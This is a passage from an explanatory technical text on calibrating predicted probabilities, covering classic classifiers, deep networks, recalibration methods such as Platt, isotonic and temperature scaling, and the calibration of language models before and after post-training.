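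A model can meet this condition while being far from the best possible predictor, as long as relabelling its outputs would not improve it. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which allows only adjustments κ whose correction, κ(v) − v, changes no faster than v itself. If the best such adjustment lowers the expected Brier score by ε, the smooth calibration error is at least ε/2 and at most √ε. For example, if ε is no more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss, with the adjustments applied to logits.

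The condition helps to predict which classifiers will be calibrated. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and assigns each leaf a probability. Relabelling its outputs gives another tree of the same shape, so training would already have found any relabelling that lowered the loss. Relabelling the outputs of a logistic regression may not give another logistic regression, because the logit must be a weighted sum of the inputs. In the staircase example, changing every prediction between 19% and 81% to 50% would lower the loss, but no choice of coefficients can make that change.

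A deep neural network should be close to calibrated if it has been trained until no gradual adjustment to its probabilities would reduce its loss much, because a few extra layers can represent any such adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation and do not prove it for real training methods. Their theorem also concerns the expected loss on new cases, while training reduces the loss on the training cases. The two losses can differ a lot when a network has memorised a small dataset.

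### Typical distortions, as known in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning algorithms on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, particle physics and medical data. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and drew reliability diagrams from separate test sets of 4,366 to 35,222 cases. Different algorithms distorted probabilities in different, fairly consistent ways.

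Support vector machines gave scores crowded towards the middle. Training finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and the score measures how far a case lies from that boundary. The loss is zero for any case far enough on the correct side, so training does nothing to separate a case that is 90% likely to be positive from one that is 99% likely. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the reliability diagrams were S-shaped. The fraction of positives was much higher than the score for cases scored somewhat above the middle, and much lower for cases scored somewhat below it.

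Boosted trees had the same S-shape on seven of the eight problems. The study's boosting method, AdaBoost, trains a long sequence of trees, giving more weight each time to the cases that earlier trees misclassified. The score is the weighted share of trees that vote for the event. Because later trees concentrate on hard cases, some of them misclassify easy ones, so even an obvious case rarely gets a unanimous vote.

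*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012), a companion study on the same eight problems, tested boosting with log loss in place of AdaBoost's own loss function. For boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, this cut the average log loss on test data by 19% compared with AdaBoost's raw votes. For full trees, it raised the average by 3%. Full trees are flexible enough to separate the training classes completely, and the predictions then went to 0 or 1, as in an overfitted logistic regression. Keeping AdaBoost and recalibrating its votes on separate data worked much better, reducing log loss by about 21%.

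Random forests showed a milder S-shape on some problems. They average the predictions of many trees that differ at random. If the true probability is zero and 5 trees out of 100 predict 1 instead of 0, the average is 5%. No tree can predict less than zero to offset this, so random errors pull extreme predictions towards the middle.

Naive Bayes, by contrast, pushed predictions towards 0 and 1. It treats the inputs as independent within each class and multiplies their evidence. Suppose the two classes are equally common and one symptom is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. A patient with that symptom has 4 to 1 odds of being sick, a probability of 80%. If the records contain the symptom twice under different names, naive Bayes multiplies 4 by 4 and gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Real inputs are seldom exact copies, but many overlap, and naive Bayes counts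 the shared evidence more than once.

Logistic regression, neural networks and bagged trees (averages of trees trained on random resamples of the data) were well calibrated on most of the problems. Logistic regression can fail in the ways described above, but on these datasets its curve was apparently close enough to the right shape. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks had the best probabilities before recalibration. Boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines had the best ones afterwards, because the boosted trees and support vector machines discriminated well but had been poorly calibrated.

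### Deep networks

By 2017, neural networks had become much larger, and Guo and colleagues found that they were no longer as well calibrated as those reported on in 2005. They compared LeNet, an older 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Across 19 combinations of network and dataset, mostly images but also news articles and film reviews, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

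They suggest that the cause is overfitting of the probabilities. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Take a two-class network that gives the correct class a logit of 3, which is a probability of 95%, on every training case. Doubling all its logits lowers the training loss from 0.049 to 0.002. Suppose the network is just as confident on new cases but is right on only 90% of them. The same doubling then raises the loss on new cases from 0.35 to 0.60. Accuracy on them stays at 90%, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the higher loss.

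Guo and colleagues observed this when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. In further experiments, ECE increased with the depth and width of the network. It was also higher with batch normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling signals inside the network, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing weight decay continued to improve calibration beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these correlations are causal.

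The contrast with 2005 may not be due to the networks alone, because the tasks had also changed. The earlier study used two-class problems with 4,000 training cases. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the gap between the older and newer networks was small, with an ECE of 3.0% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be less calibrated, contrary to what many readers had concluded. On ImageNet, several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, even before recalibration. Vision transformers, which use an architecture originally designed for language, were among the best.

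Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration error, which agrees with part of the earlier finding. One vision transformer was slightly less well calibrated than a smaller one (ECE of 0.017 versus 0.010) but much more accurate (error rate of 11.8% versus 19.4%). Minderer and colleagues calculated the loss from using such models in a system that can refer uncertain cases to a person, and the more accurate model had the lower loss in most realistic settings.

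Researchers disagree about why the newer models are better calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues point to the size of modern training sets, which brings the training loss close to the loss on new cases. But when Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one model family pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, more data had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one model's ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the three pretraining sets. They suspect that architecture matters more. Their results don't rule out the training-set explanation, because every version had its final training on the same 1.3 million images, and temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence that overfitting would cause. The results also depend on the number of bins, which changed whether more accurate models in this family appeared better or worse calibrated.

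Deep networks can also be underconfident. Some developers use label smoothing, which replaces a training label of 100% with something like 90% and spreads the rest over all classes. A network that fits these labels perfectly will assign 90% when it should assign 100%. The only family in the study trained this way, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was the only strongly underconfident one. Label smoothing can offset overconfidence, but in a direct test, Minderer and colleagues got the lowest ECE by training without it and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

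### Platt scaling

Recalibration needs labelled cases that the model did not train on. If a model has perfectly separated the classes in its training data, a recalibration function fitted to that data will learn to output only 0 and 1.

John Platt published his method for support vector machines in 1999. It puts the model's score z through a logistic regression with one input:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

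Fitting means finding the a and b that minimise log loss on the calibration cases. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Platt also moved the labels slightly away from 0 and 1 to limit overfitting. With N positive cases, the target for each is (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, so with 50 positives it is 0.98. With M negative cases, the target for each is 1/(M + 2) instead of 0.

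Platt scaling needs little data because it fits only two numbers. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases and found that Platt scaling improved the probabilities from boosted trees and support vector machines even when the set was small. The method suits these models because their distortion is S-shaped, like the fitted curve. Naive Bayes has the opposite distortion, which Platt scaling can only partly correct.

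Platt scaling can also harm a model that is already calibrated. If the input z is a probability between 0 and 1, no choice of a and b leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method distorts even perfect predictions. If z is a logit, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves them unchanged. This may be why Platt scaling pushed the predictions of well-calibrated neural networks away from 0 and 1 in the 2005 study, if it was given probabilities. Beta calibration, a later method, avoids the problem by using the logarithms of p and 1 − p as separate inputs. It has three parameters, and one setting of them leaves p unchanged. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, found it superior to Platt scaling for naive Bayes and AdaBoost.

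### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It finds the non-decreasing function m that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(zᵢ))²

over the calibration cases. The algorithm is the block-merging one described earlier for reliability diagrams. For recalibration, we keep the resulting staircase and read off the probability of each new case from the step where its score falls.

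This flexibility lets isotonic regression correct S-shaped curves, the inverted curves of naive Bayes and any other distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it also makes overfitting more likely. In the 2005 experiments, Platt scaling was better for all nine algorithms tested when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Neither method helped much with models that were already well calibrated, and both made them worse when the calibration set was small.

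The staircase is particularly weak at its ends. Whenever the calibration case with the highest score is positive, the top step is exactly 1, however few cases it contains. Suppose the top step rests on 12 cases, all positive. If the true rate there is 95%, 12 positives in a row have a 54% chance, so they are weak evidence that the true rate is 100%. Any negative case that later falls on that step has an infinite log loss. Each step also gives all its cases the same probability, which loses any information in the order of their scores.

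With more than two classes, the usual approach is to recalibrate each class against all the others and rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This can change which class has the highest probability, and Guo and colleagues found that it tended to reduce accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

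q(k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

We choose the temperature T that minimises log loss on the calibration cases. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The ranking of the classes by probability does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

With two classes, a stated probability of 0.95 has a logit of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 1.4 gives 2.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89. A temperature of 2.8 gives a logit of 1.05 and a probability of 0.74. The same two temperatures change a stated 0.60 much less, to 0.57 and 0.54, and leave 0.50 unchanged.

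Guo and colleagues compared this method with several more flexible ones. These are some of the ECE values they reported, in per cent, measured with 15 bins.

| Dataset and network | Before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.5 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet 5 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 News (articles), DAN 3 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
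| Film reviews (two classes), TreeLSTM | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Reuters (articles), DAN 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed most of the calibration error on the image datasets, so most of that error must have been general overconfidence. On Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated, temperature scaling barely changed the measured ECE (0.85% before, 0.91% after), and isotonic regression raised it slightly. Matrix scaling, which lets every class's new logit depend on all the old ones, has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling needs far less data and takes a fraction of a second to fit.

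Temperature scaling fails when a model is overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others. The model in the previous section's worked example was right 80% of the time when it gave a probability of 0.9 and 65% of the time when it gave 0.6. Correcting the first would take a temperature of 1.58, and correcting the second a temperature of 0.65. No single temperature can correct both, but Platt scaling could, with a = 0.43 and b = 0.45. For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot correct a two-class model that always overestimates one class, because it moves the probabilities of both classes equally towards or away from 50%. The values in the table cover only the top answer, and temperature scaling has done less well in work that measured every class.

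A more recent study found a smaller benefit from temperature scaling. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, trained RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to judge whether two database records describe the same thing. The model was slightly overconfident, with an ECE between about 0.004 and 0.055 on six datasets, and temperature scaling reduced this by at most 24%. On the dataset where ECE fell most, a related measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.056 to 0.063. The researchers chose the temperature to minimise ECE rather than log loss, so part of the apparent gain may come from using ECE to measure it.

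### Recalibration across many tabular classifiers

Most of these results come from images or a few old datasets. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested recalibration on tables with one row per case, the kind of data many businesses and hospitals have. They used 21 classifiers, from logistic regression and naive Bayes to recent neural networks, on the two-class tasks of TabArena, a curated benchmark. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using the other four for training and calibration.

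They compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration with two newer methods, Venn–Abers prediction and Pearsonify. Venn–Abers fits isotonic regression twice for every new case, once with the case labelled negative and once with it labelled positive. The two fits give the probabilities p₀ and p₁, which the method combines into p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). If a new case lands on a top step of 12 positives, p₀ is 12/13 and p₁ is 1, so the combined probability is 0.93, whereas ordinary isotonic regression would give 1.

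Averaged over all classifiers and datasets, Venn–Abers lowered log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly, and Pearsonify raised it a lot. But isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, nearly as much as Venn–Abers, which lowered it by 4.1%. We would expect this pattern if a few of isotonic regression's predictions of 0 or 1 were wrong, since log loss penalizes such errors far more than the Brier score does.

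Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of the runs, Venn–Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in only 50%, so the large average gains must come partly from models that were very badly calibrated. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, but it made CatBoost, a modern form of boosted trees, worse. CatBoost and TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many other tables, were among the three classifiers with the lowest log loss before recalibration, and both seldom benefited from it. Boosted trees were among the models most in need of correction in 2005, so CatBoost's low initial log loss also shows how much the distortions found then depended on the training method.

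Manokhin and Grønhaug trained the recalibrated models on less data than the originals because they had to set aside cases for calibration. They acknowledge that the study therefore cannot separate the harm caused by the recalibration functions from the harm caused by the smaller training set. The combined effect is still the relevant one for someone with a fixed number of labelled cases, because cases used for recalibration are not available for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend beta calibration and Venn–Abers as starting points, and advise checking in each case whether recalibration helps at all. Venn–Abers more than doubled the computing time for predictions.

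## Reading probabilities from a language model's token probabilities

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses a loss that is lowest when the model's token probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Base models, which have had only this training, therefore tend to give calibrated probabilities for the next token. Most calibration problems arise later, when someone converts those token probabilities into the probability of an answer, or when developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant.

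### Why next-token training favours calibration

During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. Like most neural classifiers, it minimises log loss, and each token in its vocabulary is a class.

Suppose that 70% of the passages with a certain beginning continue with "rain" and 30% with "snow". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss is 0.76. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the real frequencies. As with classifiers, if no simple adjustment could lower a model's loss, the model must be close to calibrated.

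Image classifiers are often overconfident even though they minimise the same loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while classifier developers care mostly about the error rate and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse.

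A base model learns how often each continuation appears in text. If 30% of the passages that name Australia's capital wrongly say it is Sydney, a perfectly calibrated next-token predictor gives "Sydney" 30%, even if it has other evidence that the capital is Canberra. For roughly this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

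The next token is rarely a whole answer, since a reply about the capital of France may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". The probability of the next token comes closest to the probability of an answer in multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In exam-style text, the letter after "Answer:" is usually the correct one, so if a model predicts such text well, the probability it gives a letter is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the letter is correct.

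In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and that calibration improved with model size.

### Label scoring

Many tasks have a fixed list of answers that are words rather than letters. Label scoring turns a language model into a classifier for such a task. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, set out the standard procedure:

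1. Write a prompt that contains the text and the question.
2. Append the first label to the prompt and run the model. For each token of the label, record the probability that the model gave it after the prompt and the label's earlier tokens.
3. Multiply these probabilities to get the label's score, and repeat for every other label.
4. Divide each score by the sum of all the scores.

If sₖ is the score of label k, the class probability is

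P(k) = sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ

Suppose we ask a language model whether a message expresses joy or sadness. The model gives "joy" a probability of 0.30 and "sadness" 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 goes to other text. Dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.40, gives class probabilities of 0.75 for joy and 0.25 for sadness. If every label is a single token, this is the same as applying softmax to the logits of those tokens alone.

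Label scoring restricts the answer to the listed labels, so nobody has to interpret free text. But pretraining doesn't make the 0.75 calibrated, because the training loss applied to the original distribution over all tokens, before the division in step 4. The division also hides how much probability was left out. Scores of 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same 0.75 and 0.25, even though the model had put 99.6% of its probability on text that is neither label. A low total for the labels suggests that the prompt or the labels don't suit the model.

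### What distorts the class probabilities

Some of the missing 0.60 may be assigned to synonyms of the labels. If the model gives "sad" a probability of 0.35, the total for sadness is 0.45, and the class probabilities become 0.40 for joy and 0.60 for sadness, which reverses the prediction. Adding synonyms to the list helps, but there are too many ways of saying the same thing to list them all.

Label length is another problem, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. Suppose label A is one token with probability 0.20, while label B is two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, for a score of 0.15. Normalizing these scores gives class probabilities of 57% for A and 43% for B. Some users correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which raises B's score to √0.15, or 0.39, and its class probability to 66%. This can easily overcorrect,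 because the second half of a long word is nearly certain once the model has generated the first half, so averaging over both halves inflates the score. Neither method is guaranteed to give calibrated probabilities.

When several labels begin with the same token, that token's probability can't separate them. This may happen with banking requests such as "card_arrived", "card_declined" and "card_in_transit". In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange the labels in a tree that branches where their tokens differ, and run the model at each branch. This gives the correct score for every label but takes more computation.

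A model may also assign some labels a higher probability regardless of the input text, for instance because one label is a much more common word. With lettered options, the bias can favor a particular letter or position in the list. If "yes" gets 0.70 when listed first and 0.50 when listed second, one can average the two to get 0.60, but the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options.

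The order of worked examples in a prompt also affects calibration. When Dhar and colleagues averaged one model's predictions over five orders of the same examples, its average calibration error fell from 25.7% to 21.4%. Most of the error remained, even though the averaging took five times the computation.

### Subtracting the model's preferences

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration in 2021 as an early remedy for a model's preference for certain labels. As Estienne and colleagues describe it, the method runs the model on a query with no content and records the class probabilities. It then divides the class probabilities for each real text by these and rescales the results to add up to 1.

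Suppose the model gives joy 0.80 and sadness 0.20 when the message is empty, and 0.75 and 0.25 for a real message, as above. Dividing each probability for the real message by the one for the empty message gives 0.75/0.80 = 0.94 and 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57. The corrected prediction is sadness, because the real message made joy slightly less likely.

The method needs no labelled data, but it assumes that the classes are equally common. If 80% of the messages are joyful, the model's preference for joy is accurate, and dividing by it makes the probabilities worse. Many test datasets have classes of about equal size, which makes the method look better than it would on data with unequal classes. A later, related method estimates the preference from the worked examples in the prompt. When Dhar and colleagues tried it on one model, the average calibration error rose from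 25.7% to 27.8%.

With labelled cases from the task, we can fit the correction instead of guessing it. Estienne and colleagues first measured how bad the uncorrected probabilities are, using two fairly small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, on five classification tasks. They divided each model's log loss by the log loss from always predicting the class frequencies, and its error rate by the error rate from always picking the most common class. A value above 1 means the model did worse than a baseline that ignores the text.

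| Task | Classes | Llama log loss | Llama errors | Qwen log loss | Qwen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 2.01 | 0.58 | 2.22 | 0.39 |
| Online discussions (20 Newsgroups) | 20 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 77 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 3.62 | 0.86 |

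Both models always chose labels better than chance, but in seven of the ten cases their probabilities were worse than the class frequencies. On DBPedia, Qwen made 39% as many errors as the constant guess but had more than twice its log loss.

Estienne and colleagues then recalibrated the class probabilities qₖ with

q̃ = softmax(α ln q + β)

where α is a single number that stretches or compresses all the logits, and β contains a separate shift for each class. Temperature scaling is the special case without β. The shift does the same job as the division in contextual calibration, since dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logarithm, but here the labelled data determine its size.

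Temperature scaling did much worse than the version with shifts. Estienne and colleagues infer that a large part of the miscalibration comes from a mismatch between the class frequencies implicit in the model and those of the task. Temperature scaling can't correct that mismatch, since "joy" at 0.75 remains the most probable class at any temperature. Image classifiers, for which temperature scaling works so well, have learnt the class frequencies from labelled training data, unlike a language model used off the shelf.

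Another result from the same experiments supports this explanation. When Estienne and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on labelled cases, temperature scaling became the best correction and the shifts were no longer useful. Fine-tuning had apparently corrected the class frequencies, leaving only overconfidence from overfitting.

Setting cases aside for recalibration is difficult when there are only a few dozen. Estienne and colleagues fine-tuned on 70% of the cases, fitted the temperature on the other 30%, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on all the cases and applied the same temperature. This combination gave the best or nearly the best log loss and error rate for both models on all five tasks. With the smallest sets of labelled cases, though, recalibration alone did about as well as fine-tuning alone on the two tasks with the most classes. The corrections are fitted to one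 prompt and one kind of text, and Estienne and colleagues expect the probabilities to get worse if either changes.

### Calibration from the examples in the prompt

Many users have no labelled data beyond a handful of worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Dhar and colleagues showed in October 2026 that these examples can also serve as a small calibration set. Because a language model reads a prompt in order, one can compute the class probabilities just before each example's correct label appears and compare them with that label, so twenty examples give twenty predictions with known outcomes.

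One method is to fit a temperature to the model's predictions. Dhar and colleagues instead trained a small network, CalibFormer, to estimate the probability that the model's top label is right. For each example, CalibFormer receives the model's two highest class probabilities, whether the previous prediction was correct, and the probability the model gave to the previous correct label. The text is not among its inputs, so it can't learn anything about a particular subject. They trained it once, on three language models and ten tasks, and tested it on four other language models and eight other tasks.

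These are the average calibration errors, in per cent, that Dhar and colleagues measured using smooth ECE, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The middle column shows the errors for the better of two ways of fitting the temperature.

| Language model | Uncorrected | Temperature from the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
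| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The temperature alone removed a large part of the error for three of the four models. CalibFormer's further gain seems to come mostly from its training on many tasks, because a version that received only the model's confidence and whether it had been correct did almost as well (an average error of 5.47% against 5.41%). The average Brier score over three of the models also fell, from 0.432 to 0.381, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of the calibration measure.

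In some cases where the language model was already well calibrated, CalibFormer made its calibration slightly worse. For Qwen3.5-9B on one set of product reviews, the error rose from 4.9% to 5.4%. Users can't easily tell in advance whether this will happen.

Differences in prompts and measures may explain why temperature scaling works here when Estienne and colleagues found it so weak. Their prompts contained no worked examples, and such examples may already correct some of the mismatch in class frequencies, as fine-tuning does. Smooth ECE, as used here, checks only the probability of the top label, whereas log loss depends on the probability given to the correct label.

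### Grouping open answers by meaning

Label scoring needs a list of possible answers, which a question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't provide. The usual solution is to sample many answers from the model and group them by meaning. If 35 of 50 sampled answers name Jane Austen, whatever the wording, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.70.

Nakkiran and colleagues define this precisely. A function B assigns every possible answer z to a question x to one of a set of classes, and the probability of class k is the total probability of all the answers assigned to it:

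P(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

The most probable class is the model's answer, and its probability is the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its answers are right 70% of the time when this confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels. There are too many possible texts to add up all their probabilities, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. With 50 samples and a true confidence of 0.70, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.065, so it is rather rough for a single question.

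Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why such a number should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues start from the connection between calibration and loss described earlier for classifiers. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. If we multiply the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64 and rescale, the confidence on these questions falls to 60%. The relative probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer stay the same, and the average loss falls by 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type, which depends only on the model's confidence, can lower its loss.

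It is harder to say whether training will find such an adjustment. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the very first token, which may be "The" or "It's". To do this, the network must already contain information about how likely it is to end up answering Paris. The paper's main prediction is therefore that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not it can predict the correct one.

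The theory has gaps, which Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a conjectured mechanism. The link between calibration and loss is a theorem, but they also assume, plausibly, that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. For the last step, they prove only that a model with the right information could represent the adjustment compactly.

The prediction has held up well so far in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from two collections of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models generated 50 answers to each question, and the prompts asked for one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

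Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Neither the phrasing nor the size of the model made much difference. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error. A model that is often wrong also spreads its samples over more answers, so its confidence is low too. Earlier studies had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not see this when they measured calibration over the meanings of answers.

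The pattern did not hold for chain-of-thought reasoning on the mathematics problems, where base models became underconfident. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but it led by only a small margin. If 30 of the 50 samples reach the correct number and the rest scatter, the confidence is 60%, although such answers are right nearly every time. Reasoning improves accuracy by letting the model do more work than it could before the first token, but the model can't predict the result of a long calculation before starting it, so the condition for calibration fails.

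Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter) to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to output the distribution of the model's own final answers without first generating the reasoning. On GSM8K, the models and answer styles for which the adapter succeeded were also better calibrated. The test needs no correct answers, so a developer could run it before collecting any labels.

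The method requires dozens of answers per question, and in many of the experiments another language model had to sort them by meaning. The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data.

When the probabilities of the grouped answers aren't calibrated, we can recalibrate them as we would any classifier's. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) do this in *Task-Aware Calibration* for tasks where free text stands for something simpler, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a decision to call a tool. They sample answers, convert each into its rating or decision, fit a recalibration function on labelled cases, and output the choice with the lowest expected loss.

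Suppose the samples put 55% on a rating of 5, 25% on 4 and 20% on 3, and the loss is the distance from the true rating. The best choice is the median, which is 5. If recalibration changes the probabilities to 35%, 40% and 25%, the median becomes 4, so the rating given to the user changes as well as the confidence. Tomov and colleagues report that recalibration improved results consistently across tasks. ECE was mostly uncorrelated with the size of the gain, so it was a poor guide to where recalibration would help.

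### What post-training does

Few people use base models directly. Developers first post-train them, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss, but most reinforcement learning uses a reward that is not a proper score.

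Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that on the available evidence A is right with a probability of 70%. If the model answers A with probability p and gets a reward of 1 when it is right, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the one that is correct with probability 0.7 with probability p. The expected reward for correct answers is highest at p = 1, whereas the expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Training on that reward therefore pushes the model to choose the likelier answer every time, which improves accuracy but means that p no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be correct.

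OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's calibration was very good before post-training and clearly worse after. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages of post-training by comparing three openly available versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, and it was significantly miscalibrated. Across all their experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence.

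*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, January 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with a newer type of reinforcement learning that uses verifiable rewards, where software checks each answer against a known solution. The team used one method or the other to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 labelled cases per task. One task was answering multiple-choice commonsense questions with lettered options, and the other was deciding whether a message is safe. They took the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. The results below give the largest model's accuracy and then its ECE, both in per cent. The second and fourth test sets come from collections that were not used in training.

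| Test set | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

Reinforcement learning usually gave the best accuracy, and fine-tuning always gave the lowest ECE. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the models trained with reinforcement learning had an ECE close to their error rate. On XSTest, for example, the error rate was 13.8% and the ECE was 13.5%. Their ECE improved over the starting model mainly because they made fewer mistakes.

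The starting models were already extremely overconfident, apparently because Qwen's developer had post-trained them. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning failed to correct bad probabilities, but not that it makes good ones worse. The fine-tuned models also answered immediately, while those trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning first, and that reasoning may well account for much of the gap between the two groups.

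Yaldiz and colleagues' own diagnosis is consistent with this. They sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question from the starting models and found that between 95% and almost 100% of them gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, and hardly any of them gave the answer token a moderate probability.

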